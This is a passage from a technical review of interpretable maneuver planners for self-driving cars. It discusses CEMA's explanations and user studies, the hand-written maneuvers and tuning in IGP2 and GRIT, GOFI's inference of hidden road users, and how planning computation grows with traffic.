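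CEMA then fits a logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each feature a weight for predicting whether the ego vehicle changes lanes. Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes in 80% of futures in which vehicle 1 is slower and in 25% of the others. The odds of a lane change rise from 1:3 to 4:1, a factor of 12. If this were the only feature, its weight would be the natural logarithm of 12, about 2.5. CEMA selects features with large weights as causes, and a rule-based text generator produces "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us." If a user asks why vehicle 1 will be slower, CEMA's output is that the vehicle will decelerate and turn right.

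CEMA's answers matched the captions by Albrecht and colleagues in all four IGP2 scenarios. It also identified the same causes when the first scenario was expanded to 20 vehicles and 180 features. But Gyevnar and Albrecht worked on both IGP2 and CEMA, so a match shows only that CEMA's answers fit its designers' account. The conversations were also not fully automated, because the researchers translated each question into a structured query by hand.

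CEMA's ranking may not always reflect what influenced the planner's decision. The table above compares seconds with collisions, so the order depends on how the program scales them. In these units, saving two seconds would outrank even a certain collision, which counts as 1.

The search for causes can also count an effect as a cause, because some features describe the traffic after the lane change has begun. An ego vehicle that stays behind vehicle 1 has to slow to its speed, while one that changes lanes can keep going faster. "Vehicle 1 is slower than us" therefore correlates with the lane change partly because the lane change makes it true. The answer is still reasonable here, since vehicle 1 does slow down, but the statistical weight exaggerates the evidence for it.

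CEMA also changes the planner's predictions, raising the probability of unlikely behavior so that the simulations include some of it. If there are two possible goals and IGP2 gives one a 2% probability, CEMA raises it to 10%. Gyevnar and colleagues found that the weights of the causes hardly changed even when they made all the predictions nearly equally likely, and they present this as robustness. This means that the explanations can still work with a poor predictor, but also that CEMA's ranking shows which events would affect the decision, not how likely the planner predicted them to be.

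The generated sentences also omit this uncertainty. In the second scenario, the passenger asks whether entering the junction without giving way could have caused a collision, and CEMA answers, "A collision would not have occurred." Even if none of the 100 simulations contained a collision, the true probability could be as high as about 3%. XAVI's explanations convey uncertainty better by using "likely" and "probably."

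The CEMA paper says that the method avoids surrogate models. Kuznietsov and colleagues, however, list CEMA among interpretable surrogates, which they class as post-hoc, although Gyevnar is an author of both papers. Even if a planner is interpretable by design, the sentence a passenger hears about it is still a post-hoc explanation. The advantage over a neural network is that an engineer can check the sentence against the search tree.

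A comparison with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, shows why this check is valuable. Gyevnar and colleagues gave it written descriptions of the four scenarios and judged that it identified the causes in two. Its first explanation of the lane change was that the car most likely moved to avoid a collision. This is plausible, but CEMA's simulations of the planner show that saving time mattered most. A current language model would probably explain more of the scenarios well, but its explanations would still be guesses without access to the planner.

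### How 200 people rated CEMA's answers

Gyevnar and colleagues compared CEMA's explanations with ones written by people. They recruited 54 people online, showed them short overhead animations of traffic, and asked them to explain what one car did. They selected 25 of the best answers for each of the four IGP2 scenarios. Another 200 people each watched two scenarios and rated ten explanations per scenario from 1 to 5. The ten were drawn from CEMA's five explanations and the 25 written by people. About half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold, with a note that the car itself had generated them.

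The published coefficients give these average ratings for people with no experience of automated driving:

| Explanations by | CEMA's explanations marked | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA | 3.31 | 3.09 |
| People | 3.15 | 3.10 |

Overall, the ratings of CEMA's explanations and people's explanations did not differ significantly. This is a good result for a program with a fixed vocabulary, since the researchers had selected the human explanations for quality. The paper says that CEMA did significantly better when its explanations were not labeled as the car's, but the coefficients show that it had an advantage only when they were labeled. Raters may therefore have responded more to the source than to the content.

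The evidence on trust is weaker. Of the 200 raters, 101 answered nine questions about their trust in self-driving cars before they saw any explanations, and the other 99 answered them afterwards. The average answer was 0.11 points higher in the second group. The largest difference was for "The decisions of self-driving cars are predictable", which the second group rated 3.33 and the first group 3.10. The second group also rated the other seven favorable statements higher and was slightly less wary, so the differences were at least consistently toward more trust.

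Gyevnar and colleagues report the overall difference as significant (*p* = 0.03), but their analysis counts each person's nine answers as if they came from nine different people. Someone who considers self-driving cars reliable will usually also feel safe relying on them, so nine answers from one person contain much less independent information than answers from nine people. The difference would probably not be significant in an analysis that allowed for this. The second group had read explanations by both CEMA and people, so the study cannot show that CEMA changed trust. Raters who liked CEMA's explanations trusted self-driving cars more, but they may have liked the explanations because they already trusted the cars.

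More trust is also desirable only if the car is trustworthy. The study used four scenarios in which the planner had made a good decision, so more trust seemed like a good result. A better test would include bad decisions and check whether explaining them makes people more cautious. Several participants said they would prefer the car to drive more conservatively, and an accurate explanation may strengthen that view. If CEMA explains that the car did not give way because stopping would have taken longer, a nervous passenger may reasonably trust the car less.

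### Purposes, causes and counterfactuals

The explanations from the 54 writers became part of a larger dataset, HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions). Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, used it to study which kinds of explanation people prefer. Each writer watched seven of 14 scenarios and responded to four prompts about a blue car:

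- Describe what it did.
- Explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose).
- Explain how the situation influenced it (cause).
- Describe changes to the situation that would have made it act differently (counterfactual).

Another 382 people each rated 13 of 986 answers to the last three prompts. They rated how satisfying, complete and detailed each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. The raters also judged how much each answer referred to the car's goals or intentions, to other road users, and to the road layout or traffic laws.

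Answers to the purpose and cause prompts scored slightly higher for quality than answers to the counterfactual prompt, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10. This gave no sign that asking for a purpose produced better explanations than asking for a cause. The stronger finding was that an explanation scored higher the more it was rated as referring to the car's purpose, whichever prompt the writer had received. This rating predicted quality better than the ratings for other road users or for road layout and laws.

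This correlation does not prove that adding a purpose improves an explanation. The same person rated both purpose and quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it highly on both. A purpose without detail also did poorly. In a scenario where the car turned right and stopped for pedestrians, "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06, while an explanation that mentioned obeying the law and keeping the pedestrians safe scored 4.8.

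People seem to think about cars in terms of purposes. When asked only for a description, they still used phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to" in 38% of their answers. Of the rated explanations, 73% combined at least two kinds of content. CEMA combines a purpose with a cause in the traffic, so its explanations resemble people's own in this respect. Whether the writers believed the car was self-driving or had a human driver made no measurable difference to the ratings.

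The low scores for counterfactuals do not show that people would dislike XAVI's sentences, which begin with "if". In the study, Gyevnar and colleagues asked for counterfactuals that change the situation, as in "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped". XAVI's sentences change the car's own action, as in "if the car had gone straight, it would have arrived later", which implies a purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues also draw this distinction.

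People may also prefer explanations that are not the most useful to them. Gyevnar and colleagues review earlier experiments in which counterfactual explanations helped people predict what a simple program would do. For example, learning that someone would be under the alcohol limit after three drinks helps show where the limit is. Neither the HEADD study nor CEMA's tested whether people could predict the car's next move after reading an explanation.

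The HEADD raters also could not check whether a stated purpose was true, because the researchers did not tell them where the car was going. A well-written explanation with the wrong goal might have scored as well as a correct one. The study is therefore good evidence about what people find convincing, but designers should be careful with the result. If references to purpose make an explanation more convincing, they can do so even when the purpose is invented. However, the prompts had a weak effect on trust. The purpose prompt's coefficient was 0.04, and its confidence interval included zero.

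Both studies used American volunteers who watched clips showing traffic from above, typically for 5 to 15 seconds. A passenger sees much less of the traffic and has more at stake. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study by Zhang and others (2022) in which explaining lane changes in purely tactical terms had little effect on drivers' trust. Passengers may therefore need more than the name of a maneuver, which is consistent with the HEADD finding that purposes matter.

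### Engineers as the first users

Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on systems that are interpretable by design and found only three user studies, which is few even for a young field. Most of the other papers had little to show a passenger. Only four of the 14 papers on planning and prediction describe systems that produce text, and three of those four are the ones with user studies. According to the review, only one of the three studied the effects on users at all thoroughly, and its method needs a specialized dataset already annotated with explanations. The papers without user studies mostly contain the researchers' own analysis of their systems, as the IGP2 paper does with its captions.

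Supporters of interpretable planners can reply that engineers, not passengers, are the first users. Albrecht and colleagues suggest using IGP2's interpretations for analysis and debugging, and engineers don't need a program to turn a search tree into plain English for that. They need explanations that are faithful and detailed enough to locate a fault, even if they aren't satisfying, so user studies with the public measure the wrong thing for this purpose.

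This reply is reasonable, but it also needs evidence, which so far comes mostly from individual cases. XAVI's output showed that if the ego vehicle had stayed in its lane in the first scenario, it might have hit vehicle 1, because it could not brake quickly enough when the two cars started close together. The original IGP2 experiments had not shown this. Anyone who compares two branches of GRIT's published decision tree can see the inconsistent likelihoods. Both cases show that readable models can expose problems, but not that they help engineers find problems faster.

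The most relevant user study in the review is by Mishra and colleagues, who used a decision tree to explain the actions of a learned route planner. They tested a visual display of the tree with students and experts. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, the display worked for experts and was more effective than text explanations. If this also holds for maneuver planners, the search tree itself would help engineers more than sentences from XAVI or CEMA.

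Researchers could directly test how much maneuvers help engineers by planting faults in a planner, such as a wrong reward weight or a missing start condition. One group of engineers would get the search tree and the goal probabilities, and another would get only a recording of the drive and the planned trajectories. The researchers would then compare how many faults each group found and how long it took. They could also plant faults in perception, where the tree should help much less.

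## What engineers must design by hand

IGP2 searches only over actions that engineers have written, and it assigns probabilities only to goals that their rules generate. This hand-written work makes the explanations readable, but it also limits what the car can do and predict. Neither the IGP2 paper nor the GRIT paper reports how many hours or lines of code the work took. Indirect evidence of the effort comes from the number of hand-written parts, the steps needed to add one, and the places where the parts did not fit recorded traffic.

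### The parts that people supply

| Part | IGP2 | GRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Maneuvers | Seven, each with a start condition, an end condition, a path and a speed rule | None |
| Macro actions | Five kinds, each with a sequence of maneuvers and a way to fill in their settings | None |
| Possible goals | A rule that lists the visible ends of roads, plus stopping goals | Points marked by hand at each site |
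| Goal types | Not defined in the current code | Four |
| Features | None | Nine |
| Weights | Separate sets for goal recognition and for the tree search | None, because the trees learn from data |
| Road map | Lanes and junctions, with priorities and roundabouts marked | Lanes and traffic rules, supplied with the datasets |
| Recorded driving | Not required | Required for each site |

GRIT uses features and recordings instead of maneuvers and weights, so it needs less programming but more data. However, it only recognizes goals and does not plan the car's own driving.

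The weights are probably the hardest part of IGP2 to set by reasoning alone. IGP2's *Configuration files* lists nine for goal recognition, including time, jerk, heading and curvature, and five for the tree search. According to the same page, choosing appropriate values is often "non-trivial". Albrecht and colleagues define a single reward for both purposes, but the released software lets an engineer use different weights for other drivers and the ego vehicle. This can be sensible, because other drivers may not drive as gently as the ego vehicle, but it leaves the engineer with two sets of weights to maintain.

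Engineers must also set many other numbers within the maneuvers. In IGP2's released code, "give way" has a gap time of 5, apparently in seconds, and every maneuver has a turning limit of about 0.70 radians (40 degrees) per second. The steering and speed controllers have their own settings. The maneuver names don't include these numbers, so "give way" can describe a car that requires a three-second gap or one that requires five seconds, although a passenger would notice the difference.

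Maps also need manual work. IGP2 reads road layouts in OpenDRIVE, a standard file format, but the file must also specify which road has priority at each junction and which junctions together form a roundabout. According to IGP2's *Road layouts*, common map editors support neither annotation, so a person has to add them to the file. *Road layouts* describes this as not too much work, which is plausible for a test site with a few junctions. For a whole city, someone would have to automate it or buy maps that already contain the information.

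IGP2 also allows only one speed limit per map and does not support traffic signals. Its developers have no immediate plan to add signals, because the system infers goals from how cars behave. It may therefore wrongly infer that a driver braking at a red light is about to turn.

### Adding a maneuver for a double-parked van

Suppose a van has stopped in the only lane on the car's side of a two-way street. IGP2 cannot pass it, because "change left" requires a lane that runs in the car's own direction, and the lane to the left belongs to oncoming traffic. IGP2 can only follow the lane or stop, so the car will wait until the van leaves. On a road with two lanes in the same direction, IGP2 could change left to pass the van and then change right.

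To fix this, a programmer has to write a new behavior in three layers, which IGP2's programming guide describes. An open-loop maneuver supplies the path and target speeds, a closed-loop maneuver adds the controllers that turn these into steering and acceleration, and a macro action uses the new maneuver. The table shows the functions in each layer and what they would have to do for the van. The van example is not from the guide.

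| Layer | Function | What it must do for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop maneuver | `applicable` | Decide whether the car may start to pass |
| | `_get_lane_sequence` | List the car's lane, the oncoming lane and the car's lane again |
| | `get_trajectory` | Draw a path around the van and set a speed at each point |
| Closed-loop maneuver | `next_action` | Steer and accelerate, and perhaps abandon the pass |
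| | `done` | End the maneuver once the car is back in its lane |
| | `reset` | Clear any stored information, such as whether the car has pulled out |
| Macro action | `get_maneuvers` | Chain approaching, waiting and passing |
| | `applicable` | Decide whether the whole sequence may start |
| | `get_possible_args` | List the variants, such as different points at which to return |

If the standard controllers are good enough, the programmer can leave the closed-loop layer empty and write only the other six functions. The programmer must also register the closed-loop maneuver and the macro action with the software, because prediction and planning don't use unregistered macro actions.

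The nine functions are short, but writing them takes more work because they depend on the rest of the system, and the van conflicts with assumptions in at least three existing parts.

The first conflict is in the start condition, which would naturally be "a parked vehicle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is free". But the documented `applicable` function receives only the car's own state and the road map, so it cannot check for other vehicles. The programmer could change the interface for every maneuver, or allow passing wherever there is an oncoming lane and rely on the search to reject it when it is pointless or dangerous. The second solution is easier to program, but it removes much of the benefit of start conditions, which is to rule out bad maneuvers before the search begins.

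Waiting for a gap before the pass causes another problem, because IGP2's code allows its existing "give way" maneuver to start only when the next lane is in a junction, and there may be no junction near the van. The programmer therefore has to loosen that condition, which could affect driving at junctions, or write a second new maneuver for waiting behind an obstacle.

The existing speed rule finds the vehicle in front from the list of lanes the car will use, then slows the car for it. Since the car starts and ends in the van's lane, the rule may treat the van as the vehicle in front and stop the car behind it. The adaptive cruise control in the closed-loop layer could do the same. A programmer would probably have to write a new speed rule that ignores the van but still responds to a cyclist coming out from in front of the van.

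Then the programmer has to consider the parts that nobody intended to change:

- **Goal recognition.** Other vehicles use the same library, so IGP2 will now consider that they may pass too. This helps when the car ahead pulls out around the van, since IGP2 no longer has to interpret the movement as the start of a turn.
- **The maneuver detector.** It has to give the new maneuver a probability, so it must be able to distinguish passing a van from turning left.
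- **The reward.** According to IGP2's configuration page, the safety term in the tree search is currently unused. If the macro action offers a narrow pass and a wide one, the search may prefer the narrow one, because its path bends less and only a collision counts against it.
- **The map.** It has to show where a car may legally cross the center line.

According to IGP2's *Overwriting MCTS*, new macro actions work without changes to the tree search, and programmers can replace the reward with one that includes, for example, the distance to the van.

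The new maneuver would help the car pass vans, but it could also make goal recognition worse. Suppose the programmer chose the easy start condition, which lets any car on a two-way street pass. A\* looks for the quickest plan and does not check for collisions, so for a car behind a slow truck, the ideal drive to any distant goal would be to overtake, even with traffic coming the other way. A driver who sensibly stays behind the truck would seem to be wasting time. If there is an exit just ahead that the driver would reach no sooner by overtaking, IGP2 would raise the probability that the driver is going to take it.

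An engineer could find this mistake fairly easily because the planner is readable. IGP2's guide describes options for plotting each step of the A\* search and each simulated future, and the plots would show the imaginary overtaking. The guide also warns about errors near the end of a lane and recommends a very small speed instead of zero for a stopped car. These are ordinary software problems, but a person has to check for them with every new maneuver. On IGP2's documentation page, the developers call their diagram of the software's module dependencies "unnecessarily complicated".

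The maneuver for the van might also work for a fallen branch, but not for a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each maneuver engineers add also has to work with all the earlier ones, so the testing may grow faster than the number of maneuvers.

### Signs of misfit in recorded traffic

The GRIT study is a useful test of hand-made parts because it ran IGP2's goal recognition on real drivers, whose behavior may not match the maneuver library. The study mainly aimed to compare accuracy, but its appendix shows how much adjustment the comparison needed.

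Brewitt and colleagues marked goals by hand at exits and at the visible ends of lanes. They counted a driver as having reached the first goal within a set distance of the driver's path, which was 1.5 meters at Heckstrasse, and discarded drivers who reached none. These could have included drivers who parked at the curb or turned into a driveway, whom a car on the road would still have to account for. The paper does not report how many drivers they discarded, so it is impossible to tell how often the lists of goals missed a driver's destination.

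IGP2 also needed different settings for the two datasets:

| Setting | inD (three junctions) | rounD (one roundabout) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of time to goal | 0 | 0.01 |
| Weight of angular velocity | 0 | 0.01 |
| Weight of heading | 1,000 | 10 |
| Weight of acceleration | 0 | 0.01 |
| Target length of a lane change | 20 | 10 |

The researchers scaled each reward term to a range from 0 to 1 across both datasets, so the weights are comparable. The same deviation in heading can be strong evidence against a goal at the junctions but almost no evidence at the roundabout. Suppose a driver's heading is worse than that of the ideal drive by 0.002 on this scale (an invented number). At the junctions, the reward gap is 1,000 × 0.002 = 2, and with β = 1 the likelihood of the goal falls to *e*⁻², or 0.14. At the roundabout, the gap is 10 × 0.002 = 0.02, and the likelihood is 0.98.

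Since heading is the only listed term with a weight above zero at the junctions, multiplying its weight by 100 has the same effect as multiplying β by 100. The tuning therefore changed IGP2's assumption about how rational drivers are, which is supposed to apply to people in general.

Giving time a weight of zero at the junctions also changed what an explanation can truthfully include. IGP2's standard explanation is that a driver heading for another goal would have lost time or comfort by driving this way, but lost time now adds nothing to the score there. Time still matters indirectly because A\* looks for the quickest route, but an accurate explanation would be that the car pointed in an unusual direction for that goal. This is still readable, though it sounds more like a pattern than a reason.

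IGP2 may not need retuning for every site, despite the different weights. The three junctions shared one set of weights, and Brewitt and colleagues do not report how much less accurate IGP2 would have been with a single set for both datasets. GRIT's settings for pruning the trees and smoothing the counts also differ from site to site, but a program chose them by trying many combinations.

The clearest misfit is that IGP2 sometimes found no plan to the driver's true goal. This happened in 1.0% of samples at the Neuweiler roundabout, 1.3% at Heckstrasse, 7.0% at Frankenberg and 10.1% at Bendplatz. Every one of these drivers reached the goal, so a route existed, and the fault must lie in the library, its start conditions, the map or the search. Brewitt and colleagues do not say which. Bendplatz has marked exit lanes, and a driver who crossed the markings late might have left IGP2 with no permitted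 maneuver. But Frankenberg has no such markings, so late crossings cannot explain the failures there.

A missing plan is worse than a poor one because IGP2 gives any goal without a plan a probability of zero, even if it is the true goal. The tree search then never samples that goal, and the car plans as if it were impossible. IGP2's released code includes a function that raises low probabilities, but it skips goals without a plan. An engineer could give such goals a small fixed probability instead, but the planner would also need a predicted trajectory for each one, which the library can't supply.

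### Reducing the hand work

Researchers have tried to reduce this work in several ways, and each gives up a different part of what an engineer could read.

| Approach | What people still supply | What becomes harder to read |
|---|---|---|
| Labels derived by rule from recorded driving | The names of the maneuvers and the limits that separate them | Why the network chose a label, and how the alternatives compared |
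| Discrete states learned from driving | The number of states and a simplified picture of the scene | What each state means and when the car switches |
| Decision trees learned over human features | The features and the maximum size of the tree | The purpose of an action, and any maneuver that several rules produce together |

Deriving labels by rule, as in DriveMA, requires the least programming per maneuver because the network learns the paths from human drivers. Engineers must still set the rules' limits by hand, but a badly chosen limit only mislabels some of the training data, whereas a badly chosen start condition in IGP2 can leave the car unable to proceed. The drawback of DriveMA's approach is that the path may not match the label.

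Li and colleagues want the data to determine the maneuvers because they assume that engineers cannot write rules for the large variety of unusual cases on open roads. Their network extracts *M* features from an overhead picture of the scene. With *N* discrete states, each feature has an *N* × *N* table of learned weights. The system scales each table by the strength of its feature, adds the tables, sets negative totals to zero, and converts the result into probabilities of moving from one state to another.

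These tables serve the same purpose as IGP2's start and end conditions. A hypothetical model with ten features and five states would have 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 weights. An engineer can print all of them, but no single weight means "there is a lane to the left". The features have no assigned meanings either. Li and colleagues expect them to respond to things such as lanes or stop signs, but training determines whether they do.

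Much of the hand work has also moved to the dataset and other parts of the system. The overhead pictures come from nuScenes, a dataset with 23 classes of labeled objects and 11 layers of map annotation. Another part of the system has to supply the moving target that the car follows along its lane. To get the car past the double-parked van, something would presumably have to move the target into the oncoming lane, a decision that required a new maneuver in IGP2.

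Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, keep the features readable and learn the rules. Their driving policy is a decision tree in which each test uses one feature. GRIT's trees end in a likelihood, but each branch here ends in a small linear formula for a control such as acceleration. To take an invented example, a branch might be "if the gap ahead is under 20 meters, accelerate by 0.1 times the gap minus 2", which brakes harder as the gap shrinks. A tree with eight such formulas has seven tests and uses three of them to choose each action.

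Standard training methods for neural networks improve a model by small adjustments, which is difficult with yes-or-no questions because their answers change abruptly. Earlier methods therefore trained a soft tree, in which each question weighed all the features and gave a probability of "yes". After training, they made the tree readable by keeping only the feature with the largest weight in each question. If a question had a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.5 on distance, the conversion would delete distance, although it mattered almost as much. The readable tree could then drive differently from the trained one, and often worse.

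Paleja and colleagues make the conversion part of training. At every step, the model chooses its action with the readable tree, while an approximation lets the training method adjust the underlying weights. Engineers can therefore read the same tree that the model uses to drive, so it accurately shows how the model reached its decision. In tests that included four driving tasks, the model matched or outperformed the baselines, by up to 33% in driving, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks. The researchers also demonstrated it with 14 small robot cars.

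A decision tree's rule can be faithful and still leave out what a person wants to know. For example, the tree shows that the car braked because the gap was under 20 meters, but not that the car predicted the vehicle ahead would exit or that changing lanes would have been slower. A lane change appears only as a series of steering commands from one or more branches, and the engineer has to recognize it as a lane change. The training also uses reinforcement learning, so someone still has to design a reward.

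Both kinds of tree depend on their list of features. If no feature describes a stationary vehicle with free space beside it, training cannot produce a rule for passing the van. Choosing features is probably easier than writing maneuvers, since an engineer only has to decide what may matter, not what the car should do about it. However, a missing feature is harder to notice than a missing maneuver, because it may only make some predictions a little worse, whereas a missing maneuver visibly leaves the car stuck behind the van.

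Some of the hand work can be automated without any loss of readability. OGRIT generates its list of goals automatically, and an engineer can read it as easily as GRIT's hand-marked list. Junction priorities might be automated too, since a program could often infer them from signs or from recordings of which vehicles wait for others. Automation reduces readability most when it replaces the maneuvers and their conditions, because these are the terms used to explain the planner's decisions.

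## How the computation grows with traffic and hidden road users

Maneuvers reduce the number of plans to consider for each car, but the computation still grows with the number of cars and the several goals each might have. It grows further because some drivers react to people whom the ego vehicle cannot see. In dense traffic, this growth can offset much of the computation that maneuvers save.

### Counting the searches in IGP2

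IGP2 runs two A\* searches for each goal another car might have, and repeats both for every maneuver the car may currently be executing. With three goals and seven possible maneuvers, each car requires at most 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 searches. In their town tests, Albrecht and colleagues kept eight other cars in or near the ego vehicle's range, for a total of at most 336 searches.

The real number is usually lower because some maneuvers are impossible, such as changing lanes on a single-lane road. An engineer could also skip unlikely maneuvers. The simulated detector in the experiments gave each of the six wrong maneuvers a probability of about 1.7%, so a 5% threshold would leave one maneuver per car and 48 searches in total. But if the detector gave nearly all the probability to a wrong maneuver, IGP2 would plan only from that maneuver.

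IGP2 repeats its tree search once a second. Finishing 336 A\* searches in that time on a single processor would leave about 3 milliseconds for each. Albrecht and colleagues do not report computing times, but the GRIT study found IGP2 too slow to run in real time.

IGP2 plans for each car separately rather than for every combination of the cars' goals, so the number of searches grows only in proportion to the number of cars. A ninth car would add at most 42 searches. Eight cars with three goals each have 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations of goals, and 21⁸, or about 38 billion, combinations if each car also has seven possible current maneuvers.

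### What separate predictions leave out

Separate predictions can be correct for each car and still be wrong about how the cars behave together. Suppose two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, and IGP2 gives each a 50% probability of stopping for the other. Because it samples their goals independently, both cars stop in a quarter of the simulations and neither stops in another quarter. On real roads, usually one driver stops and the other goes, so about half of the simulations show an outcome that rarely happens.

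Separate predictions also don't account for how the ego vehicle affects other drivers. Niu and colleagues tested this by comparing their planner, which updates its predictions throughout the search, with a version that predicts only once for each action. Updating increased the smallest distance to another vehicle in all four test scenes. The increase was 0.3 meters or less in three scenes, but in the fourth, where the ego vehicle moved into a gap between two cars, the distance rose from 0.97 to 4.22 meters. The larger increase is plausible because that maneuver depends most on how other drivers respond, but it comes from only one scene.

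Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provide a clearer test in *EPSILON*. A broken-down car blocks the ego vehicle's lane, so the ego vehicle has to merge into the line of traffic beside it. The EPSILON planner simulates how the other drivers would react to each of its plans. They compared it with a version that predicts how the other cars react to each other but not to the ego vehicle's plans.

When the other drivers aimed to stay 2 or 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, EPSILON and the version with separate predictions merged at almost the same average speed. When the drivers aimed for 1 second and were slower to yield, the version with separate predictions found no gap and got stuck behind the broken-down car. It averaged 7.3 m/s, compared with 10.8 m/s for EPSILON. In such traffic, a gap may open only after the ego vehicle starts to move over, so a planner that doesn't account for the ego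 vehicle's effect on other drivers can't find it.

IGP2 would probably do better than the version that got stuck, because its simulated drivers can at least brake behind the ego vehicle.

### When a driver reacts to someone out of sight

The IGP2 paper leaves hidden road users to future work. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) extends IGP2's method to include them and calls the new method GOFI (Goal and Occluded Factor Inference). An occluded factor is a road user or obstacle that the ego vehicle can't see.

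In their opening example, a car has stopped and left a gap in front of it. IGP2 might infer that the driver is letting the ego vehicle merge, as in its own test with the queue at a traffic light. But the driver may want to turn across the oncoming lane and be waiting for a car that a building hides from the ego vehicle. A driver who wanted to turn and had a clear road would waste time by stopping, so a planner that doesn't account for the hidden car will count the stop as evidence against the driver's true goal.

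The planner therefore has to infer the goal and the hidden car together. GOFI does this by adding a second unknown to IGP2's formula:

*L* = exp(β(*c*\* − *c*⁺))

*p*(*g*, *z* | driving) ∝ *L* × *p*(*g*) × *p*(*z*)

Here *g* is a goal and *z* is one possible arrangement of hidden road users. As in IGP2, the formula compares the cost of the ideal drive, *c*\*, with the cost of the real drive and its best completion, *c*⁺, but both costs assume that *z* is true. *p*(*g*) and *p*(*z*) are the priors. Hanna and colleagues set the prior for a hidden road user to 0.1 so that the ego vehicle doesn't drive as if there were someone behind every corner.

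Suppose a car slows before a junction. It may be about to turn, or going straight on and slowing for a stopped car that the ego vehicle cannot see. This example gives the two goals equal priors and uses invented cost gaps.

| Goal | Hidden stopped car? | *c*\* − *c*⁺ | *L*, with β = 1 | *p*(*z*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | No | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.9 | 0.765 |
| Turn | Yes | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.1 | 0.085 |
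| Straight on | No | −4.0 | 0.018 | 0.9 | 0.023 |
| Straight on | Yes | −0.1 | 0.905 | 0.1 | 0.127 |

The last two rows add up to a probability of 0.15 for going straight on. If the planner ignored the possibility of a hidden car, the probability would be only 0.03. The tree search samples a hidden arrangement and a goal at the start of each simulation. At a probability of 0.03, about 40% of searches with 30 simulations would never sample going straight on, compared with less than 1% at 0.15.

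The probability of a hidden car also rises, from 0.10 to 0.21, so the other driver's behavior partly makes up for what the sensors can't detect. When several cars are in view, GOFI uses the probability it calculates from one car as the prior for the next. A second car that provided the same evidence would raise the probability to 0.39. Combining the cars this way could overstate the evidence if the second driver braked only because the first one did.

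### What GOFI inferred in four scenarios

Hanna and colleagues tested GOFI in four simulated scenarios, each with one observed car, two possible goals for it, and one hidden road user:

| Scenario | Hidden from the ego vehicle | What the observed car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pedestrian crossing the road on the far side of the observed car | Slows down before a junction |
| 2 | A stopped vehicle | Changes lanes to pass it, then moves back |
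| 3 | An oncoming vehicle behind a building | Stops and waits |
| 4 | A stopped car around a corner | Slows down as it approaches a junction |

In every scenario, GOFI's probability for the hidden road user rose as the observed car drove on. A version that infers only goals, much like IGP2, always gave the true goal a lower probability than GOFI did. In Scenario 4, it settled on the wrong goal because it could explain the car's slowing down only as preparation for a turn. GOFI never settled on a wrong goal, although the true goal was hard to identify in some scenarios, even for a version with information about the hidden road user.

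GOFI also had fewer collisions than the goal-only version in all four scenarios. This comparison put the goal-only version at a disadvantage, because the ego vehicle could never see the hidden road user, even when nothing blocked its view. Hanna and colleagues therefore repeated Scenarios 1 to 3 with realistic visibility. GOFI then had no collisions, while the goal-only version still had some. A version of GOFI that planned only for the most likely combination of goal and hidden road user still had collisions in Scenario 2.

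Hanna and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions partly to the planner's fixed rate of one decision per second. At 10 m/s, a car travels 10 meters between decisions, so it may detect a pedestrian too late to react. GOFI gives the planner an earlier warning, but a planner that made decisions more often might have avoided some of these collisions without it.

The collision tests also favor caution, because a hidden road user was always present and the results don't include driving times. Hanna and colleagues tested the inference without a hidden road user in variants of Scenarios 2 and 4, where the goal-only version was better at identifying the goal. In the Scenario 2 variant, GOFI's probability for a hidden vehicle rose after the observed car changed lanes, then returned to its prior value. It is therefore unclear how often a car using GOFI would slow down in ordinary traffic for a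 hidden road user who isn't there.

### Each hiding place doubles the work

For each observed car, GOFI needs two plans for every combination of a goal and an arrangement of hidden road users. That makes 2|*G*||*Z*| plans per car, where |*G*| is the number of goals and |*Z*| is the number of arrangements. If there are *k* places where a road user might be hidden, and each is either empty or occupied, then |*Z*| = 2ᵏ.

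| Goals | Hiding places | Arrangements | Plans per observed car | Plans for eight cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 96 |
| 3 | 5 | 32 | 192 | 1,536 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,024 | 6,144 | 49,152 |

The first row, with eight plans per car, is the setting that Hanna and colleagues tested. A street can easily have five hiding places, for example behind five parked vans. The table leaves out two complications. If the planner had to consider seven possible current maneuvers, as in IGP2, the 192 plans for five places would become 1,344. And if each place could be empty or contain something stationary or moving, five places would have 3⁵ = 243 arrangements and require 1,458 plans.

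Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that GOFI may need a lot of computation in dense traffic, but they reply that the plans can run in parallel. In principle, GOFI would then take little longer than its slowest single plan. This works well for a few hiding places, because no plan needs the result of another. But it doesn't reduce the total work, and each additional hiding place doubles the number of processors needed to finish in the same time.

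The planner could reduce the computation by assuming that at most one of the places is occupied. Five places would then have six arrangements instead of 32, and a car with three goals would need 36 plans instead of 192. If each place had an independent 10% chance of being occupied, the assumption would hold in about 92% of cases. The planner would miss situations such as two children stepping out from behind different vans. OGRIT avoids all the extra plans by treating hidden information as missing, but it doesn't infer whether anyone is there.

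### Simulating only the risky combinations

The general form of this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of planning when important facts, such as other drivers' intentions, can't be observed directly. A full search branches on every action and every possible observation at each step, so the search grows exponentially with the number of steps. EUDM, the planner introduced in *Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching*, limits both kinds of branching.

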